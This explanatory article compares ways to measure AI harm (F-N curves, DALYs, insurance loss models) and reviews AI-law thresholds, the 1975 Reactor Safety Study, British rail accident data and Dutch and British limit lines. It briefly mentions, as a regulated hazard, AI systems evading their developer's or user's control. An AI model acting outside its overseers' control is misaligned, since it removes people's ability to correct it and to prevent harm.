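# Measuring AI harm with F-N curves, DALYs and insurance loss figures

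## Why AI risks need a common harm unit, and three tools from other fields

A harm unit is the quantity in which a risk assessment adds up harm, such as deaths, years of healthy life lost or dollars. Choosing one for artificial intelligence is difficult because the harms differ so much in kind. An assessor at a company or ministry might have one safety budget and three risks to rank: a cyberattack that would cost businesses billions of dollars and probably kill nobody, the release of a pathogen that could kill thousands, and a chatbot that leaves a great many of its users a little more anxious or depressed.

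Some invented figures show how the ranking of these risks depends on the unit. Suppose the cyberattack has a one-in-ten chance of happening in any year and would cause $5 billion of damage. The pathogen release has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would kill 5,000 people. The chatbot already deprives each of 2 million users of the equivalent of four days of healthy life a year. The long-run averages are $500 million of damage a year from the cyberattack, five deaths a year from the pathogen and about 22,000 lost years of healthy life a year from the chatbot. An assessor who counts deaths ranks the pathogen first and scores the other two risks at zero. One who counts damage in dollars ranks the cyberattack first. If the unit is years of healthy life, the chatbot ranks first by a wide margin, because five deaths at forty lost years each come to only 200 years.

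Commensuration means expressing different kinds of harm in one unit so that people can compare or add them. Many people dislike it, with some reason, because a single total hides what went into it and can suggest that a death is simply a large amount of sadness or money. The assessor could instead report the three harms side by side, but any way of splitting the budget would still imply a rate of exchange between deaths, illness and money. With an explicit unit, others can at least see that rate and object to it.

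### Three decisions inside any unit

Measuring AI harm requires deciding what to count. Many safety rules count deaths because they are easy to define and hard to hide, but counting only deaths leaves out injuries, illnesses and thefts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this choice in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has identified hazards. The criteria an organisation sets at that stage largely determine which impacts its later analysis will emphasise.

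Another question is how to weight different kinds of harm. A unit that includes both deaths and injuries needs a rule for how many broken legs equal one death. Counting a broken leg the same as a death is also a rule, and it is a strong assumption.

The last issue is whether harm should count for more when it is large or concentrated in one event. One accident that kills 5,000 people has the same death toll as 5,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators treat the single accident as worse, arguing that it overwhelms hospitals or destroys a community, while others count the deaths equally. The same issue arises when harm is spread thinly over millions of people, as with the chatbot, where no individual loss would make the news.

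### Risk, frequency and the value of a statistical life

Safety specialists usually define risk by the probability of a harm together with its severity. Frequency is the expected number of events a year, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. If events occur independently at a steady average rate of f a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). At a frequency of 0.01 the probability is 0.00995, so people use the two words almost interchangeably for rare disasters. At a frequency of 2 the probability is 0.86, and confusing the two causes real errors.

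The expected value of a risk is its average result over many years, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. For the pathogen it is 5,000 deaths × 1/1,000, or five deaths a year. An activity that kills five people every year has the same expected value, although almost nobody would consider the two the same kind of problem.

Regulators therefore also distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one particular exposed person dies. Societal risk is the risk that a single event kills many people. Suppose the pathogen threatens a country of 50 million. Each resident's individual risk is then one in ten million a year. Now suppose a small factory has ten neighbours, each with a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of dying in an explosion. Their individual risk is a thousand times higher, yet the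 factory's expected deaths are 5,000 times lower than the pathogen's. A rule that limited only individual risk would stop the factory and allow the pathogen work.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to put deaths and money on one scale. They take what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying and divide it by the size of the cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US federal agencies have used figures of about that size or somewhat higher. The figure is a price for small changes in risk among many unnamed people, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. Applying it to events that kill a large share of a population goes far beyond the choices from which economists derived it. It also rises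 with income, because richer people can pay more for safety.

### The thresholds now in AI rules

AI law has so far avoided most of this arithmetic by drawing a line at a certain amount of death or damage. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the leading example. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of three things in it:

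- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Property may be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

New York now has the same definition. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text through an amending bill that the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill history (2026). The version published by the New York State Senate has the same thresholds as California's law (50 people and $1 billion), covers the same three kinds of conduct, and also excludes share values. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New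 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Companies set their own thresholds, some much higher. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The framework covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, with thresholds of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or loss from one incident. OpenAI's two definitions of catastrophe therefore differ by a factor of at least 40 in people and 200 in dollars, and the company acknowledges that the definitions may differ. The higher threshold may change, since OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI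 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the framework's thresholds to a new model.

There is no industry standard to appeal to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found no common numerical definition among developers and offered "tens of billions of dollars" as a rough guide to large-scale economic damage. For comparison it cited Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies. Dividing each money threshold by the matching number of people gives a crude exchange rate:

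| Rule | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | about $20 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | about $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | very roughly $100 million |
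| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | more than 1,000 dead | tens of billions of pounds | £10 million or more |

These rates shouldn't be read as anyone's considered price for a life. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 put the casualty figure at more than 100 people, alongside the same $1 billion figure. Lowering the casualty figure to 50 doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million a person, but legislators probably did it to make the law apply to smaller disasters. Even so, the implied rates differ fivefold between two documents from the same company.

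The thresholds also don't add different kinds of harm together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's thresholds. An incident that killed 51 people would be classed the same as one that killed five million, and a serious injury counts as much as a death. Neither state specifies how likely the harm must be, beyond the words "foreseeable and material".

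Of the assessor's three risks, only the pathogen release meets every threshold in the table, and only if the model gave expert-level help. The $5 billion cyberattack meets California's threshold only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. A criminal gang that directed a model step by step could do the same damage and fall outside the definition. Damage of $5 billion is also far below OpenAI's "severe harm" standard. The chatbot meets none of the thresholds, because its harm doesn't come from a single incident or from any of the three listed kinds of conduct. The OpenAI framework also reserves its closest tracking for harms that are immediate or can't be remedied, and a slow decline in users' mood is probably neither.

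Legislators needed a threshold that would trigger duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York). A rough threshold is enough for that, but it can't be used to rank risks on the same side of it or decide how much risk is too much. Companies have done little to answer that second question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every framework scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest combination of probability and severity that the company will accept. Many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

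### Three tools from other fields

Hazard regulators, especially in the Netherlands and Britain, use the F-N curve, which plots how often, on average, accidents kill N or more people, for each value of N. They use it to decide, for example, whether a chemical plant may expand or whether a town may build houses next to one. They often compare the curve with a limit line that marks the highest frequency they will tolerate at each death toll. The curve counts every death equally, but a steeper limit line makes the regulator stricter about large accidents.

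Health economists and health ministries use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) to compare diseases that kill with diseases that mostly disable. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to time spent ill. The measure helps them decide where prevention or treatment would do the most good. Depression and malaria can go into the same total, but this requires assigning every health state a severity between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). The total gives no extra weight to concentrated harm, so a thousand DALYs count the same whether they fall on 25 people or on a million.

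Insurers measure harm in money. Before they cover a coastline against hurricanes, they run a catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of possible years and totals the losses in each. They use the average annual loss to help set premiums, and the size of rare extreme losses to decide how much capital to hold. For instance, losses have a 0.4% chance of exceeding the "1-in-250-year loss" in any one year. Prices and policy terms determine how much each harm counts, so a harm that nobody insures or pays for may not be counted at all.

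### Five questions for each tool

People have used all three tools for decades, but for floods, diseases and chemical plants. Whether any of them suits AI depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Does it cover the harms that matter?** A tool may be precise about deaths and blind to the chatbot.
2. **Can anyone estimate its inputs for AI?** Nuclear engineers often start from the failure records of pumps and valves. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, and where developers do have numbers, these often come from asking experts.
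3. **Does it treat very large events sensibly?** Some AI scenarios involve millions of deaths. A method built for accidents that kill ten or a hundred people may give absurd answers at that scale, or none.
4. **Can outsiders check its figures?** Insurers eventually see real claims. A forecast of a disaster that has never happened may face no such test for decades, and then the most anyone can inspect is the reasoning and the data behind it.
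5. **Who had the authority to set its weights?** How many injuries equal a death is a question of values, and technical skill does not settle it. California's figure of 50 people came from an elected legislature, while OpenAI chose its own figure of thousands. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, itself concedes that decisions about acceptable risk need public debate and cannot rest with companies alone.

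## Drawing an F-N curve

An F-N curve has a number of deaths, N, on its horizontal axis and F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, on its vertical axis. Anyone who has a list of possible accidents, with a frequency and a death toll for each, can draw the curve in a few minutes. Compiling a good list is harder, and most disputes about F-N curves are about the list.

### From a list of accidents to a curve

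The procedure has six steps.

1. Define the activity and the period, for example one chemical plant for one year.
2. List the types of event that could kill someone.
3. Estimate the yearly frequency and the number of deaths for each type. If the toll depends on the wind or the time of day, split the type into several, each with its own frequency.
4. Sort the list by number of deaths.
5. Start with the deadliest type and add up the frequencies, working down to the least deadly. The running total at each death toll is F(N).
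6. Plot the totals with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Suppose an invented chemical plant has three types of accident:

| Deaths | Frequency a year | F(N) at that toll | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1105 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

F(200) is the frequency of the worst accident. F(10) is 0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.0105, because an accident that kills 200 people also kills ten or more. F(1) includes all three types. Between these points the curve is flat. For example, F(2) is also 0.0105, since any accident at this plant that kills two or more people kills at least ten. The curve is therefore a staircase that goes down to the right and stops at 200. On ordinary axes, if F(1) were 20 centimetres high, F(200) would be less than a millimetre above zero, so analysts use logarithmic scales.

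The sum of F(N) over every N from 1 upwards equals the expected deaths a year. Here the sum has one term of 0.1105, nine of 0.0105 (for N from 2 to 10) and 190 of 0.0005 (for N from 11 to 200), so the total is 0.1105 + 0.0945 + 0.095 = 0.3. Multiplying each death toll by its frequency and adding the results gives the same total, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The two methods agree because an accident that kills ten people counts once in each of F(1) to F(10), ten times in all. In symbols, if accident type i has frequency fᵢ and kills nᵢ people, then Σ F(N) = Σ fᵢnᵢ.

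People often describe this sum as the area under the curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, demonstrates this with two accidents, using yearly probabilities instead of frequencies. But the area equals the sum only on linear axes. On a logarithmic plot, you can't see that the plant's three types of accident contribute equally to the expected deaths.

### Farmer's reactors and the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

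The approach began with nuclear power. Safety officials had tended to judge a reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought worth planning for. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed that they consider the whole range of accidents and accept larger ones only at lower frequencies. His diagram was the forerunner of the F-N curve but differed from it in two ways, as Griesmeyer and Okrent describe in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. The horizontal axis showed curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 released instead of deaths, and the line limited the frequency of each particular accident instead of the combined frequency of all accidents at least that large. The line's slope was 1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. To estimate deaths from a release, an analyst still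 had to know who lived around the plant and how much they would be exposed.

Two engineers from Britain's electricity board did not think this last step worthwhile, according to Griesmeyer and Okrent. At the same 1967 symposium, they argued against limits based on total casualties, saying that the uncertainty in the number was far greater than any difference the choice of site could make.

The first famous F-N curves for deaths came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to develop the study (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). No commercial reactor in the country had ever had a serious radioactive release, so he had no record to plot.

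His team calculated the frequencies using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree traces a system's possible failures back to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, for which the team had failure data. The team then combined the possible radioactive releases with weather records and census figures, which gave 140,000 combinations. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards. For one reactor, F(10) was one in 3 million a year, F(100) was one in 10 million and F(1,000) was one in 100 million. The largest accident in the results killed 3,300 people.

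The executive summary multiplied these figures by 100, the number of reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, and plotted them beside other hazards. Plane crashes killed 100 or more people about once every two years, and fires did so about once every seven. Reactor accidents would do so once every 100,000 years, the same rate as meteorites. The summary concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

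That comparison caused most of the trouble, because the curves for planes and fires rested largely on accidents that had happened and the reactor curve on a calculation, yet they looked equally reliable on the page. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some officials had wanted such a comparison from the start to prove that reactors were safe. After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the event trees and fault trees but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It thought the stated error ranges were "greatly understated", partly because data were limited and partly because the study's team could not put numbers on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several systems. In its January 1979 statement on the review, the commission withdrew its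 endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

The electricity industry's research institute had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the numbers, arguing that they were too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were probably too pessimistic. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 did more for the study's reputation because, as a history from the American Nuclear Society points out, the study had identified weaknesses that led to the accident. This vindicated the study's list of what could go wrong, but one accident that killed nobody could not show whether F(1,000) was right.

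### Curves from accident records

For an activity with many past accidents, an analyst can count them instead of building fault trees. Andrew Evans, a transport-safety researcher, did this for rail, road and air travel in Britain between 1967 and 2001 in the Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*. The rail part is easy to redo because *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun on the network since 1967. Dividing the counts for 1967–2001 by 35 years gives the F-N curve. The last column shows the 95% range that chance alone would allow around each count, if accidents are independent.

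| N | Accidents killing N or more | F(N) a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0007 to 0.16 |

The left-hand end of the curve is well supported by data. The right-hand end depends on a single accident, the Hither Green derailment of November 1967, and the uncertainty range for its frequency spans a factor of more than 200. If the record began two months later, the curve would stop at 35 deaths. One new accident can move the end just as far. Evans (2000), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, had finished analysing the years to 1997 when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999, killing 31 people. Until then, the worst accident with modern coaches had killed 13.

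A long record helps with this, but the railway has changed over that time. The rate of fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year between 1967 and 2019. There were 1.5 fatal accidents a year on average over the whole period, but Evans's trend-based estimate for 2019 is 0.17. A curve drawn from the plain average would overstate the current risk about ninefold. Evans, in *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, therefore prefers estimates that follow the long-term trend to ones that use recent years alone. Evans finds no significant change in deaths per accident, so the usual correction is to lower the whole curve and keep its shape. But with so few large accidents, a change in the shape would be hard to detect.

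Britain's rail industry also has a model, which estimates the frequency and consequences of about 130 types of accidental event. Since 2001, its estimates of yearly deaths from collisions, derailments and overruns have been 1.4 to 2.6 times those from Evans's method. For collisions between trains and road vehicles, which are far more common, the two mostly agree to within about 20%. The model's estimates may be higher because they include disasters that have not happened yet, or the model may overestimate the risk. Twelve years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

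Analysts usually show this uncertainty as a band above and below the curve. If the curve is based on a record, they calculate the band from the counts, as in the table. If it is based on a model, they run the model many times with different plausible inputs and draw, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of F at each N. WASH-1400 more simply stated an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction for probability and 4 for deaths. Its point for 1,000 deaths from 100 reactors could therefore lie between 250 and 4,000 deaths, with a probability between one in 5 million and one in 200,000 a year. These model-based bands cover only the sources of uncertainty that analysts thought to include.

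### Errors to look for

The most common technical mistake is to plot the frequency of each accident instead of the cumulative frequency. If someone divides the invented plant's ten-death accident into ten varieties, each with a frequency of 0.001, and plots them separately, every point sits at 0.001 and the plant looks about ten times safer than it is. Farmer's line encouraged this mistake because it was applied to each accident separately. Okrent (1975) explained in a letter how to correct it by treating the frequencies as a density and integrating over the range of releases. Two quick checks are that a true F-N curve never rises from left to right and that F(1) equals the total frequency of fatal events.

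Missing event types are harder to spot. WASH-1400 conceded that there is "no way of proving" that a study has included every important sequence of failures. Accident records have gaps too. Evans found no cases between 1967 and 1975 of trains hitting road vehicles away from level crossings, although such collisions happened fairly regularly afterwards, and suspects that officials had filed them under trespassing. The count also depends on how accidents are classified. In 2001 a car came off a motorway at Great Heck and derailed a passenger train, killing ten people. Evans classifies this as a road-vehicle collision, while the industry's model classifies it as a derailment. Including Great Heck and one level-crossing disaster from 1968 would raise F(10) in the table from five accidents in 35 years to seven.

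Expected deaths also depend on where the curve stops. If the analyst of the invented plant decided that accidents killing more than ten people were not credible, expected deaths would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 a year. If the worst accident killed 2,000 people instead of 200, at the same frequency, they would rise to 1.2. That would quadruple the total, but on the plot it would only lengthen the last flat step. A reader should ask whether the largest N is based on a physical limit, such as the number of people within reach of a gas cloud, or is just the largest figure the analyst was willing to assume.

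An F-N curve may leave out later deaths altogether. The reactor curves in WASH-1400 counted only people who would die within about a year of the accident. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor per year, the curves show fewer than ten deaths, while a separate table of delayed effects gives 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Anyone who looked only at the curves therefore missed most of the harm. WASH-1400 states in a footnote that it left out the delayed effects because it lacked comparable figures for fires and plane crashes.

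### What the inputs would be for an AI system

An assessor would first have to choose whether the curve covers a model, a developer or the whole industry. A curve for one model suits a decision about releasing it, and a curve for the industry suits a government. Adding up the models' curves to get the industry's would count an attack twice if two models contributed to it, and would miss cases where a criminal refused by one model turns to another. WASH-1400 could multiply one plant's accident frequencies by 100 because it assumed 100 similar plants, but it rejected multiplying by 1,000 to forecast the year 2000 because later reactors would differ. That objection applies more strongly to AI models, which change much faster than reactors.

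F(N) is a yearly figure, which is awkward for AI because a developer may replace a model within months, and the number of people using it may double in that time. Evans accounts for changing rail traffic by estimating accidents per billion train-kilometres and multiplying by the distance trains run. The equivalent for AI might be deaths per billion conversations, or per million hours of work by AI agents.

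The event list would mix very different kinds of evidence:

| Event type | Data for frequency and deaths |
|---|---|
| Crash of a driverless car | Crash reports and distances driven; enough for the left-hand end |
| Suicide or killing after conversations with a chatbot | Court cases and news reports; no reliable total, and the cause is often in dispute |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | Many recorded attacks, few deaths traceable to one |
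| Chemical or biological attack with a model's help | A few past attacks without AI, and tests of how much models help |
| AI system acting outside its developer's control | Test results and non-fatal incidents; no record of death tolls |

Only driverless cars come close to British trains. The last two rows would determine the right-hand end of the curve. They need something like Rasmussen's event trees, but his method fits them less well. Griesmeyer and Okrent noted that a Canadian scheme for reactors had difficulty fitting in sabotage because it was designed for equipment failures, whereas attackers choose the weakest point and try again.

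The pathogen release that kills 5,000 people, with a frequency of 0.001 a year, appears on an F-N plot as a horizontal line at 0.001 from N = 1 to N = 5,000. Its frequency could be estimated by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a 0.05% chance of success without AI and 0.1% with a model's help. The model then raises the frequency from 0.001 to 0.002 a year, and only the added 0.001 belongs on the model's curve. If experts put the chance of success with help anywhere between 0.06% and 1%, the model's share ranges from 0.0002 to 0.019 a year. That is a nearly hundredfold band, even without including uncertainty about the number of attempts or deaths. The stated band on probability in WASH-1400 was 25-fold, and the Lewis group thought the report's error ranges were too narrow.

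## Setting a limit line in the Netherlands and Britain

Regulators judge whether a risk is too high by comparing its F-N curve with a limit line. The line usually has the form F(N) = C/N^α, and whoever draws it has to choose a base point, a slope and any cut-offs.

The base point is a death toll paired with the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate for accidents at least that deadly. In the Netherlands it is 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year, and in Britain 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The slope α sets how quickly the limit falls as the death toll rises. The base point and slope together fix C, the height of the line at N = 1. The Dutch use a slope of 2, so C is 10⁻⁵ × 10² = 10⁻³. British guidance has used a slope of 1, so C is 2×10⁻⁴ × 50 = 10⁻².

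The further an accident's death toll is from the base point, the more the slope matters. If Britain kept its base point but adopted a slope of 2, it would tolerate accidents killing 1,000 or more people once in 2 million years instead of once in 100,000. But it would be more lenient about smaller accidents, tolerating ten or more deaths once in 200 years instead of once in 1,000.

Cut-offs determine where the line starts and stops. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, so an accident that kills fewer than ten people does not count as a group risk, however often it happens, and only the limits on individual risk apply to it. Hong Kong's line has a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which rules out larger accidents at almost any frequency. Without an upper cut-off, the formula also sets limits for accidents far larger than those it was written for.

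If all its victims are neighbours, the invented chemical plant from the previous section would fail both countries' tests, but by very different margins. At 50 deaths, its frequency is 0.0005 a year, 2.5 times the British limit. If the British line extends in both directions with a slope of 1, the plant's frequency is 10 to 11 times the limit at one, ten and 200 deaths. It is about 1,000 times the Dutch limit at ten deaths and 20,000 times at 200.

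### The origins of the Dutch line

Land is scarce in the Netherlands, so housing and chemical plants keep encroaching on each other. In the late 1970s the environment ministry arranged a trial study of six industrial sites in Rijnmond, the port area around Rotterdam, to find out whether calculated risks could help officials decide such cases. Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, recalls that everyone involved, including the companies, tried to reach realistic estimates. The estimated potential for disaster was still high, even compared with the country's flood risk. The companies did not want this widely known, and the group-risk results stayed secret for about five years. By then the government had made it compulsory to calculate and publish such risks.

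Officials chose the F-N curve partly because its shape depended much less on how the analyst grouped accidents than the shape of a plot of separate accidents did. They also liked that it had a precedent in Farmer's work on reactors, because governments, as Ale remarks, "do not like to be inventors". They already believed that a simple average of deaths was not enough and that the frequency limit should fall faster than the death toll rises, which is the reasoning behind the slope of 2.

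The inputs were weaker than the method. According to Ale, the standard failure frequencies for vessels and pipes came from a few old papers and from expert committees, and some were negotiated in an afternoon. Attempts to improve them in 2006 and 2012 produced nothing better. The Dutch line requires accidents killing 1,000 or more people to be rarer than 1 in a billion a year. No accident record could confirm a frequency that low, so whether a plant meets the limit depends entirely on the model and its inputs.

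The line entered national policy at the end of the 1980s. In 1993 the responsible minister defined it as an "orientation value", a reference that officials weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable. The explanatory notes to the current decree still describe it as a reference and not a limit value, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording*, the city's 2026 policy rule on justifying group risk. Dutch law does set a limit for individual risk. It doesn't allow a home where a person standing outdoors all year would have more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying in an accident with dangerous substances.

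A second Dutch line covers roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It has the same slope but is ten times more lenient, and it applies to each kilometre of the route.

### The 2024 reform

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 1, 2024, changed how Dutch authorities deal with group risk. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note for local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety specialists, explains why. An evaluation had found that the terminology and the F-N curve did not match how officials and citizens experience risk. Planners had also used group risk mainly to test their plans, so they discussed safety measures too late or too little. The government wanted them to consider safety while they were still designing a neighbourhood.

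The Act therefore works with "attention areas", zones around a hazard where an accident could kill people who are indoors.

| Attention area | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| Fire | Heat radiation from a burning pool or jet falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre |
| Explosion | Blast pressure falls to 10 kilopascals or, if a tank of liquefied gas bursts and burns, heat radiation falls to 35 kilowatts per square metre |
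| Toxic cloud | The gas would no longer kill people inside a building, with a maximum of 1.5 kilometres for planning purposes |

A councillor can see on a map which streets fall inside the zone, which is much easier than reading a logarithmic plot. But the zone leaves out most of what an F-N curve measures. Its outline is the same whether ten people live in it or 10,000, and probability plays only a small part in setting it. Under the 2020 plans, the boundary came from the farthest-reaching accident with a probability above 1 in a billion a year, although officials were still discussing a threshold of 1 in 100 million.

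The law still requires authorities to take into account group risk, the yearly probability that an accident kills ten or more people. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), by the fire-service expert centre Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, explains that authorities no longer have to calculate a curve to do this. They can rely on the attention areas, ask the applicant for a calculation or do one themselves.

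Many Dutch municipalities still want a figure for group risk. Under its 2026 rule, Rotterdam takes the largest ratio of the F-N curve to the orientation value and calls it the exceedance factor. If a housing plan near a hazard has a factor of 1 or less, a standard justification is enough. Planners must show, for example, that they have considered keeping a greater distance and limiting the number of people present. Above 1, they must give a "heavy" justification. This means showing either that no suitable site exists outside the attention area or that there is a compelling social reason to build there. They must also compare alternative designs with a lower group risk.

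A company that wants to open or change a hazardous site usually also needs a group risk calculation, unless very few people live or work nearby. If the result is above the line, the city requires a second calculation that includes extra safety measures. If that result is also above the line, the city may still accept the risk. It generally aims to keep group risk from rising, and it doesn't require a company that uses the best available techniques to bring existing risks down to the line.

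The group risk calculation leaves out workers inside designated risk areas, where hazardous companies cluster, and these areas cover much of the Rotterdam port. An explosion that killed 200 people at neighbouring plants there would add nothing to the calculated group risk. The city wants to know how much danger the residents outside are in, but a reader who took the result as the expected number of deaths would be badly misled.

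Group risk can also mislead planners outside the port. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, the safety consultant den Breejen (2025) finds that many municipalities now use the level of group risk to decide whether new buildings need fire-resistant or blast-resistant construction. Before the Act, they looked mainly at how much a plan would change the risk. For a plan beside a railway, the calculation covers a strip of about 52 hectares, while many plans occupy one or two. A large building 500 metres down the line can therefore push the total over the orientation value and add the cost of protection to a small new block. In one case, a new building had to be protected although it stood behind an existing building that shielded it from the railway and had never needed such measures. Den Breejen considers the figure more useful for large developments,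 where the layout of the plan itself affects the result.

### Canvey Island and the British criterion

Britain's base point comes from one site, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and gas installations stood close to a sizeable town. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published two studies of the danger there, in 1978 and 1981. Parliament discussed them, and after the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

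HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all of a company's production and storage on one site, or a whole pipeline. A company therefore cannot divide a plant into four units and apply the limit to each, which would allow a combined frequency of 1 in 1,250 a year.

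Ministers were prepared to tolerate the Canvey risk, though HSE describes it as one that society was prepared to tolerate. The plants and houses were already there, and closing an existing plant or moving its neighbours is expensive, so a limit based on such a case is likely to be lenient. HSE treats new building differently because refusing permission for houses that don't exist yet costs relatively little. Its planning advice starts from individual risk. It advises against most significant housing developments if the yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and examines cases in between more closely.

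The 2001 criterion is a single point, so an assessor has to extend it to judge an accident with 20 or 500 deaths. Inspectors used HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. It contained two lines, one with a slope of 1 through the point and another two orders of magnitude lower, below which HSE would regard the risk as broadly acceptable. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance. Neither the point nor the lines were ever legally binding, but companies using their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018).

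The guidance also gave the upper boundary as 75,000 expected deaths and the lower as 520. These figures make sense as deaths per million years. The upper figure is then 0.075 deaths a year, which matches the sum of F(N) along its line from N = 1 to 1,000. But the lower figure matches its line only if the sum stops at N = 100, so the two totals differ by a factor of 144 although the lines differ by a factor of 100. With a slope of 1, each tenfold increase in the largest accident counted adds about the same amount to the total, so a limit on expected deaths means little without a stated end point for the sum.

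### ALARP in practice

In Britain, a company may have to reduce a risk even if it is already under the limit line. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE treats this as the same test as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Between the two lines, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

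HSE's inspectors expected an operator to explain what more it could do and why it had not done it. The operator had to follow good industry practice at a minimum, whatever the calculated risk. For anything beyond that, it could compare costs with benefits. HSE valued the prevention of one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a new safety system would cut expected deaths by 0.02 a year for 25 years. It would prevent half an expected death, worth £825,000 if future benefits count in full. If the system cost £1 million, the ratio of cost to benefit would be 1.2, and the operator would normally have to install it. If it cost £10 million, the ratio would be 12, and the operator could probably refuse.

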